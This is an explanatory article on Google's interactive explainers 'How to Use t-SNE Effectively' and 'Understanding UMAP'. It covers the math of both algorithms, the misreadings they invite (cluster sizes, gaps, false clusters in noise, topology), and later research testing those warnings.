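# Google's explainers on reading t-SNE and UMAP plots: "How to Use t-SNE Effectively" and "Understanding UMAP"

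## The two articles and how t-SNE draws a map

t-SNE and UMAP are algorithms that draw two-dimensional maps of data with too many dimensions to plot directly. A scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a list of 784 brightness values, and nobody can draw a chart with 784 axes. Both algorithms replace each such list with a pair of coordinates, so that a collection of digits becomes a scatterplot with one dot per image. The general name for replacing many numbers per item with a few is dimensionality reduction, and the scatterplot that comes out is an embedding plot. t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, dates from 2008, when van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced it. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) followed in 2018. Machine learning researchers use both widely, and the plots are easy to misread.

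Two interactive web articles by Google researchers try to prevent the misreadings. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) runs t-SNE on small artificial datasets to show what its plots can and cannot reveal. *Understanding UMAP* (Coenen and Pearce, 2019) explains the newer method, compares it with t-SNE and checks which of the earlier cautions still apply. It refers to the 2016 article as "our previous work" although the two articles share a team but no authors.

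### The team and the journal

The 2016 article came out of Big Picture, a data visualization group inside Google Brain, one of Google's AI research divisions at the time. The group's web page has "Google Brain" in its heading, and Google lists the t-SNE article among the group's publications. The article acknowledges support from the Google Brain team. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the following month, gives Google Brain as the affiliation of both Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas.

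In July 2017 Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), in *PAIR*, announced the People + AI Research initiative, which later absorbed Big Picture. One of its stated concerns was what educational materials engineers need to understand machine learning systems, and *Understanding UMAP* fits that description well. It is a little unclear where PAIR sat within Google. The announcement described researchers from across the company, but Wattenberg and Viégas signed it as members of the Brain team. A biography on RStudio's *Fernanda Viegas* page describes PAIR as "part of Google Brain", and the byline of *Understanding UMAP* links to a Google address that places PAIR under Brain. It seems fair to count both articles as Brain work, even though the second names only PAIR. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, as Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and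 Brain research*.

The t-SNE article appeared in Distill, an online journal for explaining machine learning with interactive diagrams. Carter and Olah (2017, *Distill*) formally launched the journal on March 20, 2017, with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research and others. They argued that traditional venues could not carry interactive graphics, so the people who made them got no academic credit for the work. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* came out earlier, on October 13, 2016, and only one article in Distill's catalog is older. Carter and Olah described the journal as independent, but both worked at Google Brain when it launched. Wattenberg and colleagues also thank Carter for design and editorial help, so this article had close ties to the journal's editors.

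On July 2, 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus (Distill, 2021). They gave burnout as a main reason, as volunteers had spent more than 50 hours each on improving some of the early articles. The editors had also lost faith in the journal's founding idea. They now thought that institutions open to unusual formats would take a good interactive article seriously wherever it appeared, and that a journal's name did not persuade the others. Two more articles came out after the announcement. Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* page now lists the hiatus as indefinite, but the t-SNE article is still online.

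The editors recommended self-publication for most future work, for instance on one-off websites. PAIR had already self-published its UMAP article rather than going through Distill. The GitHub repository for PAIR-code's *Understanding UMAP* (2019) dates from November 4, 2019, and GitHub also hosts the finished page.

### Demonstrations on data with a known shape

In both articles, the reader can change a setting and see the plot change. The opening figure of *Understanding UMAP* has sliders for UMAP's two main settings and for the dataset, including the number of points, dimensions and arms in a star-shaped arrangement. A counter goes up as the dots move into place. Some of the figures that need more computation replay results that PAIR computed in advance. The diagrams in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, from 2016, run t-SNE in the reader's browser using tsnejs, a JavaScript version of the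 algorithm by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His documentation, *tSNEJS demo*, shows that each call to the library's main function advances the algorithm by one step, so a web page can animate the plot by redrawing the dots after every call.

Most of the datasets are artificial, and the method depends on knowing their structure in advance. Someone who plots real data, such as measurements from thousands of patients, and sees three clumps can't tell from the plot whether they are three kinds of patient or an accident of the settings. Wattenberg and colleagues generated points with known structure, including two clusters of equal spread, three clusters with one pair five times as far apart as another, and 500 points of pure noise in 100 dimensions. A clump in a plot of the noise has to come from the algorithm, because those points were generated without any clusters.

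Several of the recipes are two-dimensional to begin with, which makes for a clean test. The reader sees the true arrangement on the left and t-SNE's version on the right, and any difference can't be due to the difficulty of reducing 100 dimensions to two. In *Visualization for Machine Learning*, the slides for a later tutorial, Viégas and Wattenberg called this a "close reading" of a visualization technique. They drew a practical rule from a related case: anyone who finds something interesting in high-dimensional data should compare it with a random baseline.

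The drawback of this approach is that the examples are small and tidy, most with between 50 and 500 points. They can show that a certain distortion happens, but not how often it happens in the datasets people actually plot.

### Dimensionality reduction and the linear alternative

t-SNE and UMAP are usually compared with principal component analysis, or PCA. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and plots each item by its position along the two. The University of Washington's *Dimensionality Reduction Playground* introduces PCA as a linear technique. In a linear technique, each plot coordinate is a weighted sum of an item's original numbers, with the same weights for every item.

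A PCA plot is therefore fairly simple to interpret. The reader can see from the weights what each axis measures. The projection can bring distant items together but can never push two items farther apart, so any gap in the plot also exists in the data. Closeness is less reliable, because two dots may overlap when their items differ only in a direction that PCA dropped.

Van der Maaten and Hinton had a different complaint, that linear methods concentrate on keeping dissimilar items far apart, while for much real data it matters more to keep very similar items close together. One of their test sets, for example, contains photographs of 20 objects, each taken from 72 equally spaced angles. Pictures of one object from adjacent angles are nearly identical, so its 72 pictures form a closed loop in the space of pixel values, which may bend through many dimensions. A flat projection of the loop can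 cross over itself and put opposite views on the same spot. t-SNE drew many of the objects as clean loops.

No flat map can preserve every distance, however. In ten-dimensional space, 11 points can all lie at the same distance from one another, but on a flat page only three can. On one of their slides, Viégas and Wattenberg explain why visualizing high-dimensional data is hard with the words "Because it's impossible", next to a link to a collection of map projections. A cartographer who flattens the globe has to decide which distortions to accept. t-SNE is designed to preserve short distances even if that distorts long ones, and each step of the algorithm contributes to this.

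### From distances to probabilities

t-SNE first converts the distances between items into probabilities. Center a bell curve (a Gaussian) on item $x_i$, read off its height at every other item, and divide each height by their total:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} w_{ik}}, \qquad w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between items $x_i$ and $x_j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the height at $x_j$ of the curve centered on $x_i$. The result, $p_{j|i}$, is the probability of picking $x_j$ in a random draw that favors items closer to $x_i$. Near neighbors get almost all of the probability. An item cannot be its own neighbor, so $p_{i|i}$ is zero.

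The width of the bell curve, $\sigma_i$, has a subscript because every item gets its own. Data are usually dense in some regions and sparse in others, and a width that takes in a few neighbors in a sparse region would take in hundreds in a dense one. The user does not choose these widths. The user chooses one number, the perplexity, and for each item the algorithm searches for the width that produces it. The definition is

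$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. If item $i$ has equal probability on exactly $k$ neighbors and none on the rest, each $p_{j|i}$ is $1/k$, the entropy is $\log_2 k$, and the perplexity is $k$. With unequal probabilities, perplexity works as a count that gives partial credit. Suppose there are only two other items, at distances 1 and 2. A width of 1 yields probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18 and a perplexity of 1.6, while a width of 2 yields 0.59 and 0.41 and a perplexity of 1.97. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe perplexity as "a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbors" and give 5 to 50 as the typical range. Wattenberg and colleagues put it more loosely, as a guess about how many close neighbors each point has.

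The definition also limits perplexity to at most $n-1$ for a dataset of $n$ items, because each item has only $n-1$ possible neighbors. No width can give a higher perplexity, so a search for one will fail. Five days after the 2016 article was published, its authors revised the text to deal with perplexities larger than the number of points, and thanked van der Maaten for alerting them.

Because every width $\sigma_i$ adapts to its surroundings, the probabilities carry very little information about absolute scale. If you stretch an isolated cluster to ten times its size and keep the perplexity the same, every $\sigma_i$ in it also becomes ten times larger, so the probabilities inside the cluster do not change.

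One repair remains before the algorithm turns to the plot. The two probabilities for a pair generally differ, since $x_j$ may be the nearest neighbor of an outlier $x_i$ while $x_i$ is nowhere near the top of the list for $x_j$. t-SNE averages them and divides by the number of items:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

All the $p_{ij}$ now add up to 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this formula to handle outliers. With a single bell curve for the whole dataset, a remote item would have tiny similarities to everything, and its dot could sit almost anywhere in the plot without penalty. The averaged formula guarantees each item a minimum share of the total.

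### Similarities in the plot

The algorithm next needs a matching set of similarities between the dots $y_i$ in the plot. t-SNE's predecessor, stochastic neighbor embedding, used another bell curve for these, which led to what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the available space by four on a flat page but by 1,024 in ten dimensions. Ten-dimensional data can therefore have more items at a moderate distance from any given item than the page has room for at that distance. Their dots end up too far out, and each exerts a weak inward pull. Together these pulls crush the clusters into the middle of the plot.

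t-SNE replaces the bell curve with a Student t-distribution, whose tails fall off much more slowly (this is the "t" in the name):

$$q_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq l} s_{kl}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + r_{ij}^2}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the distance between dots $y_i$ and $y_j$ in the plot, and $s_{ij}$ is their similarity before the division that makes all the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1. To represent a similarity of 0.5, the old bell curve places two dots 0.83 units apart and the t-distribution places them 1 unit apart. For a similarity of 0.01, the distances are 2.1 and 9.9. The t-distribution therefore barely changes the spacing of close pairs but places moderately distant pairs more than four times as far apart, which accounts for much of the white space between clusters in a typical t-SNE plot.

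### The cost and the descent

A good plot is one where the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$. t-SNE scores the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

$$C = \sum_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This cost is lopsided because each term is weighted by $p_{ij}$, the similarity in the data. When true neighbors are far apart in the plot, a large weight multiplies the logarithm of a large ratio, so the cost is high. When two unrelated items are close together, the weight is close to zero and their own term adds almost nothing. That mistake is penalized only indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1, and a larger share for unrelated items leaves less for true neighbors.

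If a pair of points holds 1 percent of all the similarity in the data but only 0.01 percent in the plot, and everything else fits as well as it can, the penalty is about 0.036 (with natural logarithms). If the two figures are swapped, so that dissimilar points look like neighbors, the penalty is about 0.0095. The first penalty keeps growing as the plot places the neighbors farther apart, while the second levels off near 0.01 however dissimilar the points are.

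To lower the cost, t-SNE uses gradient descent: it starts from some layout of the dots and shifts all of them a little at a time in whatever direction reduces $C$ fastest. The gradient for one dot, which reuses the $s_{ij}$ from the t-distribution, is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j s_{ij} \, (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)$$

Van der Maaten and Hinton compare an earlier version of this formula to a set of springs between the dots, and the comparison also fits this version. If two items are more similar in the data than their dots are in the plot, $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$ and the spring pulls the dots together. If the items are less similar than their dots, the spring pushes the dots apart. In their experiments, van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps. For the first 50, they multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4, a technique they call early exaggeration. This makes clusters contract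 early and leaves empty space around them, so whole clusters can still move past one another before the layout settles.

The original algorithm starts from a random layout, or initialization, with the dots in a tiny cloud around the center of the plot. The descent then moves the dots until no small movement improves the score. The result may not be the best possible layout, and a different random start can lead to a different one. Software can also start from a PCA plot of the data, which removes the randomness from the starting positions. The example code in the journal Computo's 2023 reworking of the t-SNE paper does this, although the surrounding text still describes the random start.

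## What the 2016 article warns about in t-SNE plots

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* gives six warnings. Most of the distortions come from the algorithm's separate bell-curve width for each item and from a loss function that hardly depends on distances between dissimilar items. Researchers have since tested several of the warnings and proved versions of some.

### Settings and unfinished runs

The first dataset is two well-separated clusters in the plane, which Wattenberg and colleagues plotted at five perplexities from 2 to 100. Between 5 and 50, the range that van der Maaten and Hinton suggested, both clusters show up every time, although their shapes vary a lot. At perplexity 2, small local variations dominate the plot, and at 100 the clusters merge.

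The merged plot prompted the October 2016 correction. *SNE Dataset Functions for R*, a software package with similar data, uses 50 points per cluster, or 100 in total, which is slightly too few for a perplexity of 100. The search for that perplexity keeps widening the bell curves until every point is about equally similar to every other, and the similarities no longer distinguish the two clusters. The corrected article tells readers to keep the perplexity below the number of points.

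Stopping t-SNE too early also distorts the plot. The five plots each took 5,000 steps, but the article also shows runs at perplexity 30 that stopped after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps, where the clusters look like lines or even single points. Such "pinched" shapes usually mean that the run was too short. The number of steps needed varies by dataset, so the article advises running t-SNE until the layout stops changing.

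On real data, the best perplexity may be lower than usually advised. In 2022, researchers at Two Six Technologies made 236,496 t-SNE plots of 691 datasets and scored how well each plot preserved neighbors and distances. The best perplexity for a dataset was usually between 2 and 16. This seems to conflict with the article's results at perplexity 2, but some datasets had as few as 10 points, and the scores did not directly penalize false clusters. The study supports the broader warning about settings, because no default or automatic method did as well as trying every combination on each dataset.

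### Cluster sizes

The example for the second warning is two clusters in the plane, one ten times as dispersed as the other. They look about the same size in the t-SNE plots.

The adaptive widths cause this. If an item in the tight cluster has neighbors at distances $d_{ij}$ and a matching item in the loose cluster has them at $10d_{ij}$, the second bell curve is also ten times as wide. The exponent in the formula for its height is then

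$$\frac{(10\,d_{ij})^2}{2\,(10\,\sigma_i)^2} = \frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

so $p_{j|i}$ does not change. If both clusters are isolated, the rest of the algorithm receives the same numbers for each and has no reason to draw one larger.

In 2021 Narayan, Berger and Cho, in *Assessing Single-Cell Transcriptomic Variability through Density-Preserving Data Visualization*, measured how much information this removes from single-cell data, in which each item is a cell and the numbers record the activity of its genes. For 41,861 immune cells from lung cancer patients, they compared how spread out each cell's neighbors were in the data and in the plot. On a logarithmic scale, the $R^2$ between the two was 0.004 for t-SNE, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Other settings did not raise it above 0.05.

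Their alternative, den-SNE, adds a term to the t-SNE cost $C$:

$$C_{\text{den}} = C - \lambda \, \mathrm{Corr}(r^{\text{data}}, r^{\text{plot}})$$

Here $r$ is the logarithm of an item's local radius, a weighted average of the squared distances to its neighbors, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the new term. A layout now scores better if items with widely spread neighbors in the data also have widely spread neighbors in the plot. On the same cells, den-SNE reached an $R^2$ of 0.650. The UMAP version, densMAP, raised UMAP's $R^2$ from 0.045 to 0.590.

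These results support the warning but qualify its wording, "Cluster sizes in a t-SNE plot mean nothing". Narayan and colleagues found that a cluster's size mostly reflects how many points it contains. The 9,217 neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) from blood took up much more of the t-SNE plot than the 2,861 from tumors, although den-SNE indicated that the two groups were about equally varied. A big cluster in a t-SNE plot is therefore some evidence that the group has many members, but not that its members vary widely.

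Kaminski and Koch (2026), in *χ-SOM*, repeated the article's test with perplexities from 5 to 100 and with both random and PCA starts. No combination preserved the difference in density. The paper introduces a rival method that does preserve it, but the algebra above also predicts that t-SNE would not.

### Distances between clusters

For the third warning, Wattenberg and colleagues generated three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At perplexity 50 the plot shows this arrangement well, but at lower values the clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried shows the arrangement well.

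The bell curve falls so quickly that it barely distinguishes between far and very far. If the points in a cluster have a standard deviation of 1 and the bell curves have a width of 1, the height at distance 1 is 0.61. At distance 10 it is $e^{-50}$, about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. At distance 50 it is $e^{-1250}$, about $10^{-543}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. These last two heights are both practically zero, so t-SNE gains almost nothing by placing the nearer cluster closer.

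This also explains why perplexity 50 works for the smaller clusters. An item in a cluster of 50 has only 49 others around it, so a bell curve that stays inside the cluster can't give a perplexity of 50. The curve has to widen until it includes part of another cluster, starting with the nearest. In a cluster of 200, each item has 199 others around it, so even a perplexity of 100 fits inside the cluster. Real datasets tend to have clusters of several sizes, so one perplexity may not suit them all.

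With so little attraction between clusters, their arrangement depends heavily on where the dots start. On 15,500 artificial points in 15 clusters, which belong to three larger groups, t-SNE with a random start shows the clusters well but places the isolated ones almost arbitrarily. Starting from a PCA plot improves the large-scale arrangement without harming the local structure. A 2019 protocol for single-cell data combines this start with multi-scale similarities, which use two perplexities at once, 30 and 1 percent of the number of items. The second is large enough to pull related clusters together. On 23,822 mouse brain cells, the standard method mixes groups of neurons with groups of non-neural cells, while the protocol preserves much more of their arrangement. The protocol can still misplace rare cell types, which barely affect the PCA plot and may end up in the middle of the map.

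The warning therefore applies most strongly to t-SNE with a random start and one ordinary perplexity. But a good start does not make the gaps proportional. In Kaminski and Koch's version of the three-cluster test, starting from PCA instead of at random made little difference. The unequal distances appeared at roughly three times the default perplexity, then disappeared as the number of points grew.

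The gap between two clusters is also a poor guide to how distinct they are. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved that t-SNE separates compact clusters if they are far enough apart in the data. A reader of a plot reasons in the other direction, from the picture to the data, and Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that this inference can fail badly.

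They measure the strength of a clustering with the silhouette score. For each item, let $a$ be the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ the average distance to the closest other cluster. The item's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the overall score is the average over all items. A score near 1 means tight clusters far apart, and 0 means minimal separation. The theorem applies to any dataset with such a score, provided each cluster has at least two items. For any $\varepsilon$ above 0 and up to 1, there is another dataset whose score is $\varepsilon$ times as high but which has exactly the same possible final t-SNE layouts at every perplexity. So a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

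The proof adds a constant $c$ to every squared distance:

$$e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + c)/2\sigma_i^2} = e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2} \, e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}$$

The extra factor is the same for all of item $i$'s neighbors, so it cancels when t-SNE divides by the total. Suppose items in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and items in different clusters are 10 units apart. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to about 100.0 and 100.5. The silhouette score drops from 0.9 to about 0.005, but the plots t-SNE can produce do not change.

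This is partly a strength. Random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and because t-SNE ignores that amount, it can find real clusters that the noise nearly hides. But the plot does not show how faint those clusters were. Bergam and colleagues built a weakly clustered counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the t-SNE plots of the two datasets were hard to tell apart. Many people reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact equivalence, but data with very different cluster strengths still produced similar plots.

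Bergam and colleagues also proved a result about outliers, which the 2016 article does not cover. In a finished t-SNE plot of a large dataset, an item's dot can't be much farther from the rest than 3.27 times their diameter (or 3.27 units, if the diameter is below 1), however remote the item is in the data. In practice, the ratio of distance to diameter rarely exceeded 0.2. The limit exists because t-SNE averages similarities in a way that guarantees each of the $n$ items at least $1/(2n)$ of the total similarity, so even an extreme outlier is attracted to some other dots. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA mostly kept them apart.

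### Clusters in random noise

The fourth warning is that t-SNE can show clumps in pure noise. The 500 points in the example come from a Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions with the same spread in every direction, but the plot at perplexity 2 shows dramatic clumps.

In a cloud like this, most pairs of points are about the same distance apart (roughly 14, with a standard deviation of about 1). Every point still has some nearest neighbors by chance, and a perplexity of 2 concentrates the probability on a few of them. t-SNE pulls these chance neighbors together, and the cloud breaks up because there is almost no attraction between other pairs.

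At perplexity 30 the dots form an even disc. This fits the data, because points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian lie near the surface of a sphere and are spread evenly over it. The disc can still look suspicious, because a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud would be denser in the middle. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* describes this plot as more accurate than any linear projection.

Nearly equal distances can make t-SNE very unstable. Bergam and colleagues proved that any two layouts t-SNE can produce from the same number of points at the same perplexity can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In a demonstration, they started with 200 points at exactly equal distances, and changes of about 1 percent or less produced strikingly different plots. But they chose these changes deliberately, so the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary noise will form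 clusters at ordinary settings.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, explain the false clumps with what they call a leave-one-out map. They freeze a finished plot, add one new item to the data, and find the position for its dot that gives the lowest cost:

$$f(x) = \arg\min_y L(y; x)$$

Here $L(y;x)$ is the loss from placing the new item $x$ at position $y$. Ordinary t-SNE assigns positions only to the items in its dataset, but $f$ gives a position to any possible item. The method assumes that adding one item would barely move the other dots. In their tests on datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 points, the other dots moved by about 3 to 7 percent relative to the layout's overall size.

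They then took 500 points from two overlapping clusters and moved an extra point in a straight line from the center of one cluster to the center of the other. At perplexity 5, the loss that t-SNE minimizes has many small dips where dots get stuck, and the plot breaks into small false clusters, which strengthens the fourth warning. At perplexity 50, the extra point's dot stays with the first cluster until the point is 47 percent of the way across, then jumps to the other cluster by 48 percent. Points that belong about equally to both clusters end up at the edge of one or the other, so the overlap disappears from the plot.

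The jump adds to the 2016 warnings because it creates a false gap at a perplexity within the recommended range. It can also hide items that don't belong in a cluster. Liu and colleagues plotted a neural network's internal representations of photographs and texture images together. The textures were unlike anything in the network's training data, but some of them landed inside clusters of deer, trucks and cars.

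One suggested remedy for small false clusters is to raise the perplexity only until the most unstable dots become much more stable, because very high values can merge real clusters. This gave a perplexity of 25 for a set of 421 mouse stem cells.

### Shapes

t-SNE can show the shape of a cluster at some perplexities. The article's first example for this fifth warning is a long cloud in 50 dimensions, whose standard deviation is 1 along the first coordinate, 1/2 along the second, 1/3 along the third and so on. The first coordinate alone accounts for about 62 percent of the variance. At high enough perplexities the plot is clearly elongated, while at low ones the same meaningless clumps appear as in the noise. A low perplexity links each item to so few others that the plot loses the overall direction of the cloud.

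The other example is two parallel lines of 75 points each, with a little noise. At some perplexities, t-SNE reproduces them fairly well, but even then the lines bow slightly outward. The middle of each line is denser than the ends because points there have neighbors on both sides, and t-SNE expands dense regions, which is also why it evens out cluster sizes.

Uneven sampling can also distort shapes. In simulations by Narayan and colleagues, t-SNE gave extra room to a region simply because it contained more points. When biologists plot cells along a path of development, a long or wide stretch may only mean that they collected more cells from that stage.

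### Topology

The last warning concerns topology, the properties of a shape that survive bending and stretching, such as whether a loop is closed. The article's first example, on containment, uses two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions, both centered on the same spot, with one packed 50 times as tightly as the other. At perplexity 30, the plot correctly shows the small group inside the large one but greatly exaggerates the small group's size.

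At perplexity 50 the outer group becomes a ring, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure in the data. If the outer group has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, its points are typically about 7 units from the center and 10 units from one another. Each outer point is therefore closer to the inner group than to most of its own group, and all the outer points are at a similar distance from the center, so a ring is a reasonable way to draw them in two dimensions.

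Two linked rings in three dimensions come out as separate loops at low perplexities, and only higher values show some connection between them. A trefoil knot, a closed loop that you can't untangle without cutting, shows the effect of the random start. In two of five runs at perplexity 2, t-SNE drew a circle, which loses the knot but keeps the loop closed. The other three runs broke the loop, each in a different way. Five runs at perplexity 50 looked the same apart from rotations and reflections. Wattenberg and colleagues conclude that some layouts are easier to optimize than others, and they advise looking at several perplexities before drawing conclusions about topology.

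But a high perplexity does not always prevent breaks. Liu and colleagues ran t-SNE at perplexity 150 on 1,000 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet curled into a spiral, and the plot split the continuous sheet into two pieces. They attribute the break to the same kind of jump that separated the overlapping clusters, so seeing the same picture in several runs would not be enough to rule out a false break. In a blog post, Zhong advises readers to stop thinking of t-SNE and UMAP as "manifold learning methods", that is, methods that recover a continuous surface from the data.

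Liu and colleagues look for such breaks by moving each item in the data a moderate distance in six directions and recording the farthest that its dot moves. The highest scores on the Swiss roll were where the sheet had split. Other diagnostic methods marked most of the plot as unreliable or found only the general area. The exact calculation took about 35 seconds per dot for one set of image data on a laptop, but approximations and a preliminary screening step cut the average to about half a second.

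## What "Understanding UMAP" and the umap-js library added

UMAP was less than two years old when Coenen and Pearce wrote about it, so they had to explain the algorithm as well as its pitfalls. UMAP first builds a graph in which weighted links connect each item to its nearest neighbors in the data. It then arranges the dots so that linked items end up close together.

### Building the graph

The user chooses the number of neighbors, $k$, with a setting called n_neighbors. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance from item $i$ to its neighbor $j$, and let $\rho_i$ be the distance from $i$ to its closest neighbor. The weight of the link from $i$ to $j$ is

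$$u_{j|i} = e^{-(d_{ij} - \rho_i)/\sigma_i}$$

and items outside the list of neighbors get no link. The closest neighbor always has a weight of 1. For each item, UMAP searches for the $\sigma_i$ that makes the weights add up to $\log_2 k$, much as t-SNE searches for the width that gives the chosen perplexity.

Suppose $k$ is 4 and an item has neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weights must add up to 2, so $\sigma_i$ is about 1.64 and the weights are about 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. If the distances are 10, 20, 30 and 40 instead, $\sigma_i$ becomes 16.4 and the weights stay the same. An isolated cluster therefore produces the same links when all its distances grow tenfold, so UMAP loses cluster size too.

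Subtracting $\rho_i$ removes more information. An item whose nearest neighbors are at distances 101, 102, 103 and 104 is probably an outlier, but those neighbors also get weights of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Its link to the closest neighbor is as strong as any link in a dense cluster.

The link between two items can have a different weight in each direction, $a$ and $b$. UMAP combines them as $a + b - ab$, the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. For example, weights of 0.54 and 0.30 combine to 0.68. If only one item has the other on its neighbor list, $b$ is zero and the link keeps the weight $a$.

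UMAP's developers derive these rules from topology. They assume that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface where the scale of distance varies from place to place, and they call the graph a fuzzy topological structure. Coenen and Pearce offer a simpler picture, in which a circle grows around each point until it overlaps with others, and the connection becomes less certain as the circle grows. A slider lets the reader change the radius. The software needs only the lists of neighbors and their distances, and doesn't draw any circles.

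### Arranging the dots

For two dots at a distance $r_{ij}$ in the plot, UMAP defines a similarity of

$$v_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\,r_{ij}^{2b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are now two constants that set the shape of the curve. If both are 1, this is the curve that t-SNE uses. UMAP calculates them from its second main setting, min_dist, which controls how tightly dots may pack. At the default of 0.1, $a$ is about 1.58 and $b$ about 0.90.

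The published loss function compares these similarities with the combined weights $u_{ij}$ from the graph:

$$L = -\sum_{i<j} \left[ u_{ij} \log v_{ij} + (1 - u_{ij}) \log (1 - v_{ij}) \right]$$

The first term pulls linked dots together and the second pushes unlinked dots apart. A dataset of 70,000 items has about 2.45 billion pairs, nearly all of them unlinked, so calculating all the repulsion would be very slow. UMAP takes a sample instead. It selects each link with a probability equal to its weight and moves the link's two dots closer together. For each selected link, it also picks random items, five by default, and moves one of the two dots away from them.

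### The toy data and the mammoth

One figure in the article is a grid of 30 plots of the same toy dataset, with n_neighbors from 5 to 100 and min_dist from 0 to 1. Low values of n_neighbors preserve fine detail and lose the overall arrangement, and high values do the reverse. For min_dist, Coenen and Pearce first write that larger values favor broad structure, then that larger values put less emphasis on it. Since min_dist affects only the curve used to place the dots, not the graph built from the data, it is probably safer to treat it as a control for spacing.

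The best-known demonstration uses 50,000 points from a three-dimensional Smithsonian model of a woolly mammoth skeleton. UMAP lost almost all of the overall shape when n_neighbors was very low, but the shape returned as n_neighbors increased. With t-SNE, the overall shape began to emerge only at a perplexity of about 1,000, and the plots varied widely from run to run, while UMAP's looked much the same each time.

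The article also compares the two methods on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing in ten categories. Both put sandals, sneakers and ankle boots near one another, but UMAP separated groups of related categories more clearly.

UMAP did worse than t-SNE on one toy dataset, a tight cluster inside a wide, sparse one. It blended the two clusters, especially when the data had many dimensions. Coenen and Pearce suggest that distances in high dimensions are so similar that UMAP links the edge of the inner cluster to the outer one. UMAP's weights show how these links form. In the 2016 version of this test, a typical outer point is closer to the inner cluster than to other outer points, so its nearest neighbors are all in the inner cluster. Subtracting $\rho_i$ then cancels the distance to them, and the outer point gets a full-strength link to the inner cluster. Inner points don't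 have outer points among their own nearest neighbors, but UMAP keeps one-sided links because it combines the weights from the two directions as $a + b - ab$.

### Five cautions

Coenen and Pearce end with five cautions that apply the 2016 article's advice on t-SNE to UMAP. Four are warnings about settings, cluster sizes, distances between clusters and random noise, and the fifth is to look at more than one plot.

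"Understanding UMAP" is not entirely consistent about how to read the arrangement of clusters. It first says that relations between clusters in UMAP are "potentially more meaningful than in t-SNE". A few paragraphs later, it cautions that the distances between clusters "are not meaningful", though it also says UMAP preserves their positions better. These statements could both be true if a plot shows which clusters are neighbors but not how wide the gaps are. The article never says this explicitly, and a reader could cite it for or against an interpretation that relies on the distances between clusters.

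### Where the global structure comes from

Coenen and Pearce attribute UMAP's better global structure to its "strong theoretical foundations". Later work found a simpler cause, the initialization. Most t-SNE programs started from random positions, while the Python version of UMAP starts from a spectral layout, which places the dots using eigenvectors of a matrix built from the neighbor graph. This layout can show the large-scale arrangement before UMAP moves any dots.

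*Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (Kobak and Linderman, 2021) separated the two factors. Becht and colleagues had argued in 2019 that UMAP preserved global structure in single-cell data better than t-SNE did. Kobak and Linderman repeated the comparison on the same three datasets, of 320,000 to 820,000 cells, and added UMAP with a random start and t-SNE with a PCA start. The table gives the correlation between distances in the data and distances in the plot.

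| Method and start | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, spectral | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The starting layout matters much more than the algorithm, and it also explains why UMAP's plots look so alike from run to run. Kobak and Linderman plotted random subsets of 200,000 cells and measured how well each plot matched the plot of the full dataset. With random starting layouts, the correlations were between 0.06 and 0.33 for both methods. With informative ones, they rose to between 0.92 and 0.98 for t-SNE, and to 0.94, 0.98 and 0.49 for UMAP.

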